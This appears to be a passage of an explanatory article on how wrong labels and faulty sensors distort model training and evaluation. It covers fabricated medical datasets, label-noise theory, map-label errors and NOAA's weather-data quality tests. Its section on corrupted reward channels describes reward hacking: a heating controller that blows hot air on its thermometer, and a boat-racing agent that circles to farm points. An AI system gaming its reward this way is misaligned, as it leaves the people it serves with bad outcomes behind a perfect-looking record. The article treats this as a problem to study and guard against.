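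The tables would do little harm if people used them only for practice, but many papers drew clinical conclusions from them. The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Researchers had built 11 of the models into computer or phone tools, and two stroke calculators were still publicly available. According to ERR Novaator, M. Karpagam, an Indian computer engineer who co-authored one of the papers, said that developers often test algorithms on public data and that the team had not planned to draw clinical conclusions.

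Three models had evidence of use in clinical practice. Retraction Watch describes one paper whose authors planned to use their model at a hospital in Indonesia, another whose authors claimed theirs had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. These are the authors' own claims, and nobody has established how many patients were involved or whether any were harmed. A medical device patent also cites one of the models, but this doesn't prove that the device uses it.

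The models also appear in 86 review articles. Barnett called this "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review check the data behind each study. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when authors defend a dataset by its popularity. After Gibson and Barnett criticised one paper on PubPeer, a site for commenting on published research, an author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. By that reasoning, each new paper would make the data more trustworthy even if nobody had checked it. The journal later retracted the paper because its authors could not provide information on the data's provenance or accuracy.

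Kaggle replied that it relies on its community to report where data comes from. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data on the site is "entirely legitimate" but "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". The spokesperson also said that the two datasets do not violate Kaggle's terms of service. When Gibson complained directly, a representative told him that the company was working on ways to highlight synthetic data better and that it was unclear what response he wanted.

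That is a reasonable defence of synthetic data that its creator labels as synthetic, because nobody is misled by it. It doesn't work as well for the stroke table, because an uploader who cites a confidential source implies that the patients are real. Self-reporting also doesn't protect against uploaders who are mistaken or dishonest, and Kaggle gives rankings and badges to users whose datasets become popular. Kaggle does remove some datasets. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that Kaggle took down a collection of images, supposedly of stroke patients, that included film stars, but the reason was copyright infringement.

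### How common false data is

Two tables that Gibson found suspicious can't show how common such data is. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, made a better attempt to measure this by examining 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He had patient-level data (a spreadsheet with a row for each patient) for 153 of them and only the manuscript's summary figures for the rest.

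Carlisle published the results in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021). He defined false data broadly, including figures or tables copied from other published work, duplicated blocks within a spreadsheet, impossible values and incorrect calculations. He called a trial a "zombie" if it contained so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted it if the problems had been discovered after publication.

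| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-level data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Summary figures only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All submissions | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

Neither of Carlisle's categories requires proof of dishonesty, since an incorrect calculation can be an honest mistake. People who repeat his figures sometimes overlook this. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that 26% of the 153 trials "contained fabricated data", but Carlisle's 26% is the share he judged fatally flawed.

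The gap between 44% and 2% is the most useful result for anyone deciding whether to trust a dataset. It probably arises because most of the problems don't show up in a table of averages, since it seems unlikely that researchers who sent in their spreadsheets were about 27 times as likely to have false data. Mo and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that is consistent with this. A strict test of the summary figures from 5,087 trials found highly improbable patterns in only about 1.6% of those that journals had not retracted.

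Part of the gap could still come from which trials had spreadsheets. Carlisle had patient-level data for 56 of the 96 trials from China but only 22 of the 87 from South Korea, so the 153 trials with such data were not a random sample. If editors were more likely to ask for the data when a trial already looked odd, 44% is too high for submissions as a whole. If Carlisle's judgements are correct, the overall rate is at least the 14% he found, and would be about 44% if the trials he saw only in summary contained false data as often as the others.

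Even a precise rate for *Anaesthesia* would not apply to medical research in general. The journal covers one specialty, which has produced some notorious fabricators. Submissions include papers the journal rejected, and authors can send a rejected trial to one journal after another, so several journals might count the same bad trial. One person, who was looking for problems, made all of these judgements.

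The 44% is also a share of trials, not of labels. A trial with one duplicated block of ten patients counts the same as a trial with no real patients. Someone who pooled the 153 spreadsheets into a training set would therefore know that many of its sources contained false data, but not what share of its labels were wrong.

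## What bad labels do to a model and to its score

The harm that wrong labels do depends mostly on whether the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, so it can't be judged from the share of wrong labels alone. If one label in ten is wrong, training may still produce nearly the same model as correct labels would, and a test may still rank two models correctly. But if the same share of errors falls on different labels, the worse model may score higher.

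### Forecasts scored against a thermometer

Take a model whose temperature predictions are typically off by 1.0 °C. "Typically" here means the root-mean-square error: square each error, average the squares and take the square root. The developers can't observe this true error, because they have only a thermometer's readings to compare the predictions with. If the readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, independent of the model's own mistakes, the squares add:

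measured error = √(1.0² + 0.5²) = √1.25 ≈ 1.12 °C

The model looks slightly worse than it is. Every other model gets the same extra 0.25 under the square root, so the ranking doesn't change.

If the thermometer also reads 1 °C high and the model was trained on its readings, the model has the same offset, which cancels out when the two are compared. The measured error is still 1.12 °C, but the true error is √(1.0² + 1.0²) = 1.41 °C.

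A model that learned from an unbiased thermometer would do badly on this test, even though it is better:

| Model learned from | True error | Error measured with the biased thermometer | Error measured with an unbiased thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased thermometer | 1.41 °C | 1.12 °C | 1.50 °C |
| Unbiased thermometer | 1.00 °C | 1.50 °C | 1.12 °C |

The measured errors are symmetrical, so a developer with both thermometers could tell from the scores that the readings differ, but not which thermometer is wrong.

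Drift is more confusing because it looks like a problem with the model. Suppose a model is trained on the first year of readings from the drifting thermometer described earlier, whose error grows by 0.1 °C a month. The model learns the average offset of 0.6 °C. In the second year the readings are 1.8 °C too high on average, so the model seems to predict 1.2 °C too low. Its measured error is about 1.7 °C, although its true error is still under 1.2 °C. Retraining it on the newer readings, which is the natural response, would lower the measured error but raise the true error to about 2.1 °C.

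Random errors do less harm in training than in any single reading. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average label for each kind of example, and random errors average out as examples accumulate. Missing values stored as zero still shift that average, so in the earlier example of a 20 °C room with 5% false zeros, the model would predict 19 °C. A model that minimises absolute error would predict the median label, which is still 20 °C.

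### Accuracy on yes-or-no labels

For labels with two classes, such as "low oxygen" and "normal", developers often report accuracy, the share of examples on which the model's answer matches the label. Write *A* for the true accuracy, *A*′ for the measured accuracy and *e* for the label error rate. An answer can match a label because both are right. It can also match because both are wrong, since with only two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. If the label errors are independent of the model's mistakes, these two possibilities have probabilities *A*(1 − *e*) and (1 − *A*)*e*, so

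*A*′ = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*A*

Suppose a task has two classes and the label errors are independent of the model's errors. When 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. In general, when a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, a model with true accuracy *a* scores *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*. Label error therefore multiplies the gap between two models by 1 − 2*e*, here reducing it from 5 points to 4. The better model still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but at exactly half, every model scores 50%.

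A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, but the developers can compensate by collecting more labels. If both models answer the same test questions, detecting the difference takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels, or about 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate. The developers can also solve the formula for *A* if they have a trustworthy estimate of *e*.

### How a shared fault reverses a ranking

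The formula fails when a model's errors match the errors in the labels. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients and uses pulse oximeters to decide who was short of oxygen. The oximeters read too high for 100 patients who were short of oxygen, so they are recorded as normal.

Model P learned from arterial blood tests and is right on 92% of patients, both where the oximeter was right and where it was wrong. Model Q learned from old oximeter records. It is right on 93% of the 900 patients with correct labels, but it repeats the oximeter's mistake on 90 of the other 100.

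| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the 900 correct labels | 828 | 837 |
| Answers that match the 100 wrong labels | 8 | 90 |
| **Score** | **83.6%** | **92.7%** |
| Right answers on the 100 mislabelled patients | 92 | 10 |
| **True accuracy** | **92.0%** | **84.7%** |

Q scores 9.1 points higher than P on the test but is actually 7.3 points worse. The formula for independent errors predicts P's score correctly but underestimates Q's, at 77.8%.

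These numbers are invented, and few real faults would be so neatly shared, but the effect can be calculated for other cases. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and a model repeats the fault on a share *r* of those, its score differs from its true accuracy by *e*(2*r* − 1). This adds 8 points for Q (*r* = 0.9) and subtracts 8.4 for P (*r* = 0.08). If only 1% of the labels were wrong, the same values of *r* would still shift the comparison by about 1.6 points in Q's favour, enough to reverse a close result.

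The one warning sign is that Q's score of 92.7% is too high. When label errors are independent of a model's mistakes, even a perfect model should score only 1 − *e*, or 90% in this test. But a developer can notice this only by knowing that 10% of the labels are wrong, and a weaker model could share the fault and still score below 90%.

### When training tolerates wrong labels

Wrong labels can do surprisingly little harm in training if they are wrong at random. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) studied labels with two classes, positive and negative. They assumed that each label has its own independent chance of being wrong, and that this chance depends only on the example's true class. Write *a* for the share of positives recorded as negative and *b* for the share of negatives recorded as positive. The two rates must add up to less than 1. If *p* is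 the true probability that an example is positive, the probability that its recorded label is positive is

*p*′ = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

A higher *p* always gives a higher *p*′, so the errors never change which of two examples is more likely to be positive. When *a* and *b* are equal, *p*′ is above one half exactly when *p* is, so the classifier that best predicts the faulty labels also best predicts the true ones.

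Unequal error rates move the cut-off. Suppose clerks miss 40% of the cases of a disease and never invent one (*a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0). Then *p*′ = 0.6*p*, which exceeds 50% only if *p* is above 83%. A model trained on these records would call a patient healthy even when the true chance of disease was 80%. Natarajan and colleagues proved that anyone who knows the two rates can restore the correct decision, here by lowering the model's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3.

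Their experiments show that this can work well, but only with enough data. On a standard artificial dataset with two inputs, an ordinary classifier reached 90.8% accuracy with clean training labels and 88.5% after they flipped 40% of them. On a set of 270 heart-disease records, one of their noise-tolerant methods reached 83% with 20% of the labels flipped but only 57% with 40% flipped. Always giving the more common answer would be right for 56% of those records.

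Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to more than two classes. They asked which losses, the penalties that training tries to minimise, lead to the same best model with and without label errors. Their condition is simple to check. Take any prediction, work out its penalty under each of the *k* possible labels and add these up. The total must be the same constant *C* for every prediction. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and the wrong ones fall evenly on the other classes, then

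average loss on noisy labels = (1 − *ke*/(*k* − 1)) × average loss on clean labels + *Ce*/(*k* − 1)

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so if the factor in front of the clean loss is positive, the model with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean ones. The factor is positive when the error rate is below 50% with two classes, or below 90% with ten. Counting mistakes is a loss of this kind, and with two classes its factor is the 1 − 2*e* that shrinks the gap between two scores.

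Absolute error also meets the condition. It adds up the differences between the model's predicted probabilities and the label, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, does not meet the condition. Its penalty has no upper limit, so a network that confidently gives the right answer to a mislabelled example can incur a very large loss.

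Ghosh and colleagues tested this by randomly changing training labels and scoring the networks on clean ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, making 60% of the labels wrong cut accuracy from 99.4% to 58.9% for networks trained with cross-entropy, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% for those trained with absolute error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the same share of wrong labels cut accuracy with absolute error from 78.1% to 53.3%, although 60% is well below the theorem's limit.

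That drop doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the best possible models and doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Ghosh and colleagues also derived a guarantee for finite datasets, but it weakens as *e* rises. With two classes and 40% of the labels wrong, the allowance for limited data is five times as large as with correct labels. *L_DMI* (2019), which proposes another noise-tolerant loss, cites two further problems. Absolute error performs poorly with deep networks, and these networks can memorise completely random labels, which means they can also memorise the errors in a training set.

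### Why the guarantee fails for systematic errors

A systematic fault breaks the assumption that label errors are independent of the example. Ghosh and colleagues have a result for error rates that vary between examples, but its conditions are strict. Wrong labels must still be spread evenly across the other classes, and the best model must have zero loss on clean labels. The error rate must also be below (*k* − 1)/*k* for every example, not just on average.

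In the hospital test, 10% of the labels are wrong on average, which would be harmless if the errors were random. But if the oximeter gives the wrong answer for 80% of dark-skinned patients in a certain condition, the factor 1 − 2*e* is −0.6 for them. Because the factor is negative, a model lowers its training loss by giving these patients the wrong answer, and more records of the same kind make it more confident in that answer.

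To learn systematic errors like these, the model has to be able to recognise the affected examples. Suppose a tenth of the records come from a clinic that always enters the opposite answer. If nothing in the inputs distinguishes its patients from other patients, 10% of the labels for each kind of patient are wrong, and training can still find the right answer. If someone adds a column with the clinic's name, the model can learn to reverse its answer for that clinic. A postcode or the brand of scanner might have the same effect. Dataset builders often add such columns because they raise the score, but here the score would rise because the model matched the clinic's wrong labels.

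In *Detecting and Refurbishing Ground Truth Errors During Training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline three parts of the heart in ultrasound images. They used 500 images with hand-drawn outlines and deliberately damaged some of the training outlines by leaving out part of a structure, moving its boundary, or merging it with its neighbour. The errors could affect any structure in the random version, while the systematic version repeated the same mistake every time, such as labelling the heart muscle as part of the chamber it surrounds.

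Random errors had little effect on the final outlines. Systematic errors did more damage, particularly moved boundaries and merged structures, but the network still performed reasonably well until about half the labels were wrong. This is roughly the threshold that theory predicts. Islam and colleagues chose the damaged images at random, so the network could not tell which ones were damaged. If a patch of muscle is labelled "chamber" in fewer than half the images, its most common label is still "muscle". A real annotator who always made this mistake on scans from one machine would do more harm, because the network could learn to recognise the machine. The experiment didn't test that case, so its reassuring result applies only to systematic errors scattered at random.

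### Map labels cut from the wrong place

A correct record can also end up on the wrong example, like the Argo temperatures assigned to the wrong depth. Self-driving cars use detailed maps of lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings. Making these maps with survey vehicles is very expensive, so researchers are training models to draw them from a car's camera images. Ordinary cars could supply plenty of training images in places that already have a map. The label for each image would be the piece of map around the car's recorded position. If that position is wrong, the label shows the wrong piece of road, even if the map is perfect.

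In *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026) simulated positioning errors in Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with accurate positions, by adding errors to the positions used for the training labels. They trained the same kind of model on each version and scored it on unaltered labels from other places. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the real one, and the score, from 0 to 100, averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

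The errors imitate three kinds of positioning fault. In drift, a car loses its satellite signal, and its recorded position slides away for 4 to 10 seconds, then jumps back. Jitter shifts each recorded position independently to one side or another, as in raw satellite readings. Wandering makes the recorded path sway smoothly around the real one.

| Position errors in the training data | Labels altered | Score |
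|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.8 |
| Drift of up to 2 m and 1° | Half | 43.1 |
| Drift of up to 1 m and 0.5° | All | 43.0 |
| Drift of up to 2 m and 1° | All | 38.9 |
| Jitter of up to 2 m | All | 42.1 |
| Jitter of up to 2 m and 3° | All | 34.0 |
| Wandering of up to 2 m, with the heading adjusted to match | All | 27.0 |

Errors in the car's heading did more harm than errors in its position. If the recorded position is 1 metre off, the whole label moves by 1 metre. If the heading is 3° off, a lane line next to the car hardly moves, but one 30 metres ahead moves by about 1.6 metres, which is more than even the loosest limit allows.

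This also explains why wandering lowered the score so much. A car normally points the way it is travelling, so positioning software may adjust the recorded heading to fit the recorded path. When the recorded path sways, the adjustment turns a position error into a heading error. In one pair of drift experiments without other heading errors, switching this adjustment on lowered the score from 41.1 to 39.3.

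Blumberg and colleagues also conclude that damage grows faster than the share of bad labels. Altering half of the labels lowered the score by 2.7 points and altering all of them lowered it by 6.9, whereas a proportional effect would have been a loss of about 3.5 points at the halfway mark. This evidence is weak because they report no repeat runs, and adding heading errors of up to 0.3° to one of the jitter experiments raised the score by 1.2 points. The 0.8-point difference from a proportional effect could therefore easily be chance. The large losses in the table are much safer to rely on.

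The simulated errors have no preferred direction, so they partly cancel out over many images. But if every car in a fleet recorded its position 1 metre too far to the left, the model would probably learn to draw every road 1 metre off. This would show up in scores on accurate maps, but not in scores on maps cut out using the same fleet's positions, because those maps would contain the same error. The same problem arises when a model is trained and tested on readings from one biased thermometer.

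### When the faulty sensor supplies the reward

The models discussed so far all learned from a fixed set of labels. Such a model can inherit a fault from its labels but can't make the fault more common in them. If a thermometer is wrong in one hour out of a thousand, about one label in a thousand is wrong.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. A program, known as an agent, takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to choose actions that bring in more reward. The reward serves as ground truth, but the agent's choices affect how often the sensor is wrong.

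A house's heating controller might have only one thermometer, in the hall. It can set the vents in 1,000 ways, and its reward is highest when the thermometer reads exactly 21 °C. One setting blows warm air straight at the thermometer, keeping the reading at 21 °C but leaving the bedrooms at 14 °C. Under the other settings, the reading changes a little whenever someone opens a door. A controller that tries every setting will settle on the one that heats the thermometer. A fault in one setting out of 1,000 then affects the house for almost every hour of the day, while the record shows an ideal temperature.

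The controller can do this without any notion of cheating. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a real program that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game. It circled in a lagoon, where it kept hitting the same targets, and lost every race but scored about 20% more points than a winning strategy would have. The fault there was in the scoring rule, but a learner exploits a faulty sensor in the same way.

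### Why readings alone cannot solve the problem

Everitt and colleagues give each state, or situation the agent can be in, two rewards between 0 and 1. In the heating example, each vent setting is a state. The true reward is what the designer wants, and the observed reward is what the agent receives. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

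They first prove that the problem has no general solution if the fault can take any form. In the example above, the proof would compare the house with a second one where every true reward *r* is replaced by 1 − *r*, so comfortable settings are bad and uncomfortable ones are good. The second house's thermometer is wrong in exactly the way that makes every observed reward the same as in the first house. The controller gets identical information in both houses, so it behaves identically. At every step its true rewards in the two houses add up to 1, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. They conclude that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest possible worst-case regret.

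An engineer would rule out the second house as absurd, using knowledge of thermometers and people that the controller can't get from the readings. The theorem therefore mainly shows that designers need to state what they are assuming about the sensor.

Everitt and colleagues next suppose that only a few states have false rewards, that good states are plentiful, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, they construct cases in which an agent that maximises observed reward has nearly the worst possible regret, as does a more careful agent that treats each reading only as evidence about the true reward. Such a controller may know that up to two vent settings cause false thermometer readings, but with one thermometer it can't find out which settings they are.

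### Cross-checks and deliberate randomness

One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state from another source. If the house has only a hall thermometer, all the evidence about the hot-air setting comes from an instrument that the hot air is heating. An occupant's report that the bedroom is freezing is evidence that the vent can't affect. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if, for every state, it has either one view known to be reliable or more than 2*q* views of which at most *q* are false. In the second case, a majority vote gives the answer. If at most two of the house's thermometers can be wrong, five are enough, but with four the vote could tie if the two wrong ones agreed.

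In practice, *q* is hard to know, because five thermometers of the same model on the same circuit could all fail together, as the sensors in the Intel laboratory did when their batteries ran down. The proof also requires correct views to agree exactly, which real thermometers don't. And it assumes that a state's fault never changes, which a drifting sensor would violate.

If no independent view is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent optimise less thoroughly. Their "quantilising" agent tries every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. Suppose one of the controller's 1,000 settings is false and good settings are as plentiful as the theory requires. With the recommended threshold of about 0.97, at least 32 settings qualify, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the false one. Its regret is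 guaranteed to be at most about 0.06 per step, compared with nearly 1 for the agents that always choose the setting that looks best.

A simulation tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, a few good squares were worth 0.9, and empty squares were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard method, settled on the false square. With four good squares available, it recorded an average reward of 0.92, but its true reward was 0.009, far less than it would have got by standing on an empty square. A quantilising agent recorded almost the same reward, 0.92, and its true reward was 0.77.

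In some runs the quantilising agent picked the false square and stayed there, which the average does not show. When the grid had only one good square, the agent's average true reward was between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. Choosing at random helps a heating controller only if many vent settings actually warm the house.

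## Checking instrument readings

A heating controller with a single thermometer can't identify its false readings, but someone checking a weather archive can compare each reading with the day before, the same week in other years and nearby stations. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) makes all of these comparisons automatically in GHCN-Daily, its worldwide archive of daily temperature, rain and snow.

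*Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations* (Durre, Menne and colleagues, 2010) describes the 19 tests used to check the Global Historical Climatology Network's daily archive. At the time, the archive held more than 1.5 billion values from over 40,000 stations, too many for people to review every suspect one. The tests flag values without deleting them. According to NOAA's *README FILE FOR DAILY GLOBAL HISTORICAL CLIMATOLOGY NETWORK (GHCN-DAILY)*, each value in the data files has a space beside it for a letter showing which kind of test it failed.

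### The 19 tests in order

The archive first checks for repeated and impossible values. One test flags any day on which the high and low are both exactly 0 °C (or 0 °F at US-run stations, which report in Fahrenheit), to catch missing temperatures stored as zero. Another finds copied blocks of data. At Lardeau, Canada, the daily highs for April and May 1967 match day for day. Twenty identical highs in a row also trigger a flag, but snow depth has to stay the same for 90 days, because snow can lie undisturbed for months. Another test flags heavy rain totals that recur suspiciously often, such as the 162 totals of exactly 51.1 mm at Balmaceda, Chile, between 1973 and 1976. Values beyond a world record, such as a temperature above 57.7 °C, usually come from wrong units or an undocumented code for missing data.

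Two tests then compare each value with the station's history for that time of year. One sorts the values for a calendar month and looks for a large gap. In the August records from Tbilisi, Georgia, a few daily rain totals of 999 mm, another missing-data code, are more than 300 mm higher than any other value. The other test flags a temperature at least six standard deviations from the station's average for that part of the year. On 12 June 1975, Thule in Greenland reported a low of −19.4 °C. The average was −1.2 °C and the standard deviation 2.43 °C, so the reading was 7.5 standard deviations below average. Rain totals don't follow a bell curve, so their threshold is a multiple of the station's 95th percentile for wet days.

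Six tests check for contradictions within a station's record. At Clay City, Illinois, the temperature was −6.7 °C when the observer took the reading on 28 February 1985. The recorded low for the next 24 hours was 3.9 °C, which is impossible because that period began at −6.7 °C. The low was also above the previous day's high of −1.7 °C. It therefore contradicts two values, each of which contradicts nothing else. One test flags the value with the most contradictions, then repeats until none remain. Other tests in this group flag a temperature at least 25 °C above or below both the day before and the day after, or new snow when the temperature stayed at 7 °C or higher for three days.

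Another test predicts each temperature from three to seven neighbouring stations within 75 km. It flags a reading that differs from the prediction by at least 8 °C and by at least four standard deviations of the prediction's usual error. A simpler test checks whether any neighbour had similarly unusual weather. On 15 February 2002, the low at Hackberry, Louisiana, was 14.8 °C below its long-term average. No neighbour's departure from average came within 11 °C of that on the same day, the day before or the day after. The 3.1 °C error in the Paris high on 15 April would be too small for either test to detect.

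Three final "megaconsistency" tests compare each value with all the values in the station's record that passed the earlier tests. Two January lows from 1929 at Jan Mayen, a Norwegian island in the Arctic, were above 10 °C, but the highest January high that passed the other tests, in a record running from 1921 to 2009, was 9.5 °C.

| Group, in order | Tests | Share of all values flagged | Estimated false-alarm share |
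|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated and impossible values | 5 | 0.0209% | 3% |
| Outliers for the place and season | 2 | 0.0055% | 12% |
| Contradictions within a record | 6 | 0.2068% | 0% |
| Conflicts with neighbours | 3 | 0.0094% | 9% |
| Conflicts with the whole record | 3 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| **All tests** | **19** | **0.2427%** | **1%** |

Contradictions within a record account for about 85% of the flags. The outlier and neighbour tests, which people usually think of first, flag far fewer values, and a larger share of their flags are false alarms (10% and 13% respectively). Durre and colleagues kept both tests because most of the errors they catch would otherwise be missed.

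### Why the order matters

Each test ignores the values that earlier tests flagged, which keeps bad values out of later calculations. Suppose a station has 100 readings for one part of the year, of which 95 are near 10 °C and five are the missing-data code −999. The codes lower the mean to about −40 °C and raise the standard deviation to about 220 °C. Each −999 is then only 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, so an ordinary six-standard-deviation test would flag none of them. The archive reduces this problem by giving extreme values less weight in its averages, but removing impossible values first is safer.

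The order of the tests also protects correct values from being flagged because of wrong ones. If a day's low is higher than its high, a test may be unable to identify which is wrong and has to flag both. But if the outlier test has already flagged the low, the high is kept. Comparisons between stations run late because a wrong reading at one station can make a correct one nearby look suspicious.

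### Setting the limits by hand

A common way to set a limit is to choose a number of standard deviations. *Strategies for Evaluating Quality Assurance Procedures* (Durre, Menne and Vose, 2008) explains why this is a poor guide. If readings follow a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations flags 0.27% of them even when every reading is correct. GHCN-Daily flags a smaller share with all 19 of its tests combined.

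They recommend inspecting the values that a test flags. Their example is a test for excessive daily rain, which divides each total by the station's 95th percentile for that time of year. They ran it on US records from 1961 to 2004, sorted the results by size, drew ten values at random from each size range and judged whether each was an error. They could consult scans of the observers' original forms, hurricane tracks, local newspapers and totals from nearby stations. Judging a value took about five minutes on average, and they counted a questionable one as half an error.

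| Flag totals at or above | Values flagged | Estimated valid values among them | False-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times the 95th percentile | 276 | 8 | 3% |
| 9 times | 403 | 39 | 10% |
| 8 times | 524 | 100 | 19% |
| 7 times | 709 | 211 | 30% |
| 6 times | 1,190 | 596 | 50% |

Lowering the limit from nine to eight times the 95th percentile adds 121 flags, and about half of them mark rain from real storms. One is the 488 mm that fell at Benevides, Texas, on 11 September 1971, when Hurricane Fern came ashore. That total was 8.7 times the 95th percentile, and several nearby stations also reported very heavy rain. The overall false-alarm share of 19% looks tolerable only because the flags counted include obvious errors that a higher limit would also have caught.

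GHCN-Daily's developers allowed each test a false-alarm share of up to 20% and chose the limit that caught the most errors within that allowance. No limit for snowfall outliers met this standard, so they left that test out. The estimates are rough, since five errors in a sample of ten are compatible with a true error share anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

Inspecting the values a test flags doesn't show which errors it misses, so developers sometimes plant false values in good data and count how many the test finds. This measures how well the test finds errors like the planted ones, which may not resemble real ones.

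### What a false-alarm share of 1–2% means

The 19 tests flagged 3.6 million values, or 0.24% of the archive, with what Durre and colleagues call a "false-positive rate" of 1–2%. In statistics this term normally means the share of valid values that a test flags, and their abstract defines it that way. But they calculated it by dividing the number of valid values flagged by the total number flagged, which gives the false-alarm share. Only the second meaning fits the numbers, because 1–2% of the valid values would be 15–30 million false alarms, several times the total number of flags. A false-alarm share of 1–2% means 36,000–72,000 false alarms, or less than 0.005% of the valid values.

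The 1% comes from adding up the estimates for the separate tests, and the 2% from a final review of 125 flagged values, which found the equivalent of three valid ones. With a sample that small, the true share of valid values among those flagged could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%. Menne, Williams and Vose (2009) estimated 8% for a similar series of tests on a network of US stations.

The reviewers' counting method also makes the result look better than it is. When several values contradicted one another, the reviewers counted all of them as invalid if at least one was wrong. A correct high flagged along with a wrong low therefore did not count as a false alarm. Since most flags come from contradictions, well over 2% of flagged values could be correct, and deleting every flagged value would discard those readings too.

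The same review examined 25 snow depths that had passed every test and judged two of them wrong. This sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows that errors remain after testing, so 0.24% is not the archive's label error rate either.

### What has changed since 2010

GHCN-Daily now has more than 100,000 stations. NOAA's *Global Historical Climatology Network daily (GHCNd)* reports that the tests flag about 0.3% of nearly 2 billion values, and it still gives the 2010 estimate of 1–2% false alarms. Several tests now also cover soil temperatures and the temperature of water in evaporation pans. One flag is for values that failed a check on the length of a multi-day total, and another is for the results of official investigations through a system called Datzilla.

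A newer test flags snow reported outside the plausible season, which it estimates from data for the station and others at a similar latitude. NOAA estimates that 50% of the snowfall flags and 75% of the snow depth flags are false alarms, far above the archive's limit of 20%, and intends to improve the test. For now, someone building a dataset of unseasonal snow should not simply drop the flagged values, because at least half of them are probably real.

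### Why these tests miss drift

These checks do little to catch drift. If a thermometer's error grows by 0.1 °C a month, each reading is almost the same as the previous day's and plausible for the season. The error would take 80 months to reach the 8 °C limit in the neighbour test, and even then the test probably wouldn't flag it. The test recalculates the usual relationship between a station and its neighbours for each month, using about two months of data. The thermometer drifts by only 0.2 °C in that time, and the calculation treats the rest of the error as a normal difference between the stations.

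A better approach is to keep the expected relationship fixed and track the difference over time. Suppose the monthly difference between a station and its neighbours normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A limit of three standard deviations, or 1.5 °C, would catch the drift in month 15 if there were no noise.

A cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, finds it sooner by adding up small differences that all point the same way. Each month the checker adds the new difference *d*ₜ to a running total, subtracts a small allowance so that ordinary noise doesn't build up, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. With an allowance of 0.25 °C:

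*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ − 0.25)

The alarm sounds when *S* goes above a limit, here 2.5 °C. Again ignoring noise, it does so in month 10:

| Month | Difference from neighbours (°C) | Cumulative sum (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.20 |

The cumulative sum detects drift earlier than the plain 1.5 °C limit without raising more false alarms. If the noise is independent from month to month and follows a bell curve, a healthy station crosses the plain limit in either direction about once in 370 months. A pair of cumulative sums, one for each direction, gives a false alarm about once in 465 months. But noise reduces the sum's advantage, because a drifting station can cross the plain limit early by chance. It is more likely than not to do so by month 11, while the sum typically reaches its limit in month 8 or 9.

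The last month when the sum was zero also gives a rough date for the start of the problem. Here that is month 2, so a dataset builder would know to distrust almost everything the station recorded afterwards. A sum for falling temperatures works the same way with the signs reversed.

### Comparing stations in pairs

A growing difference between a station and its neighbours may come from a faulty neighbour rather than the station itself. If one of three neighbours starts reading 0.9 °C too high, the average of the three rises by 0.3 °C and the station appears to have cooled. Climate scientists often face this problem, because over a century most stations move or change instruments, and there may be no record of when.

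*Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons* (Menne and Williams, 2009) describes an automatic method that compares monthly temperatures between pairs of stations. If station A moves to a cooler site in 1990, its differences from stations B, C and D all shift that year, while the differences among B, C and D do not. A is the only station common to all the pairs that shifted, so the method attributes the shift to A. It also uses any records of station moves and new instruments to help identify shifts.

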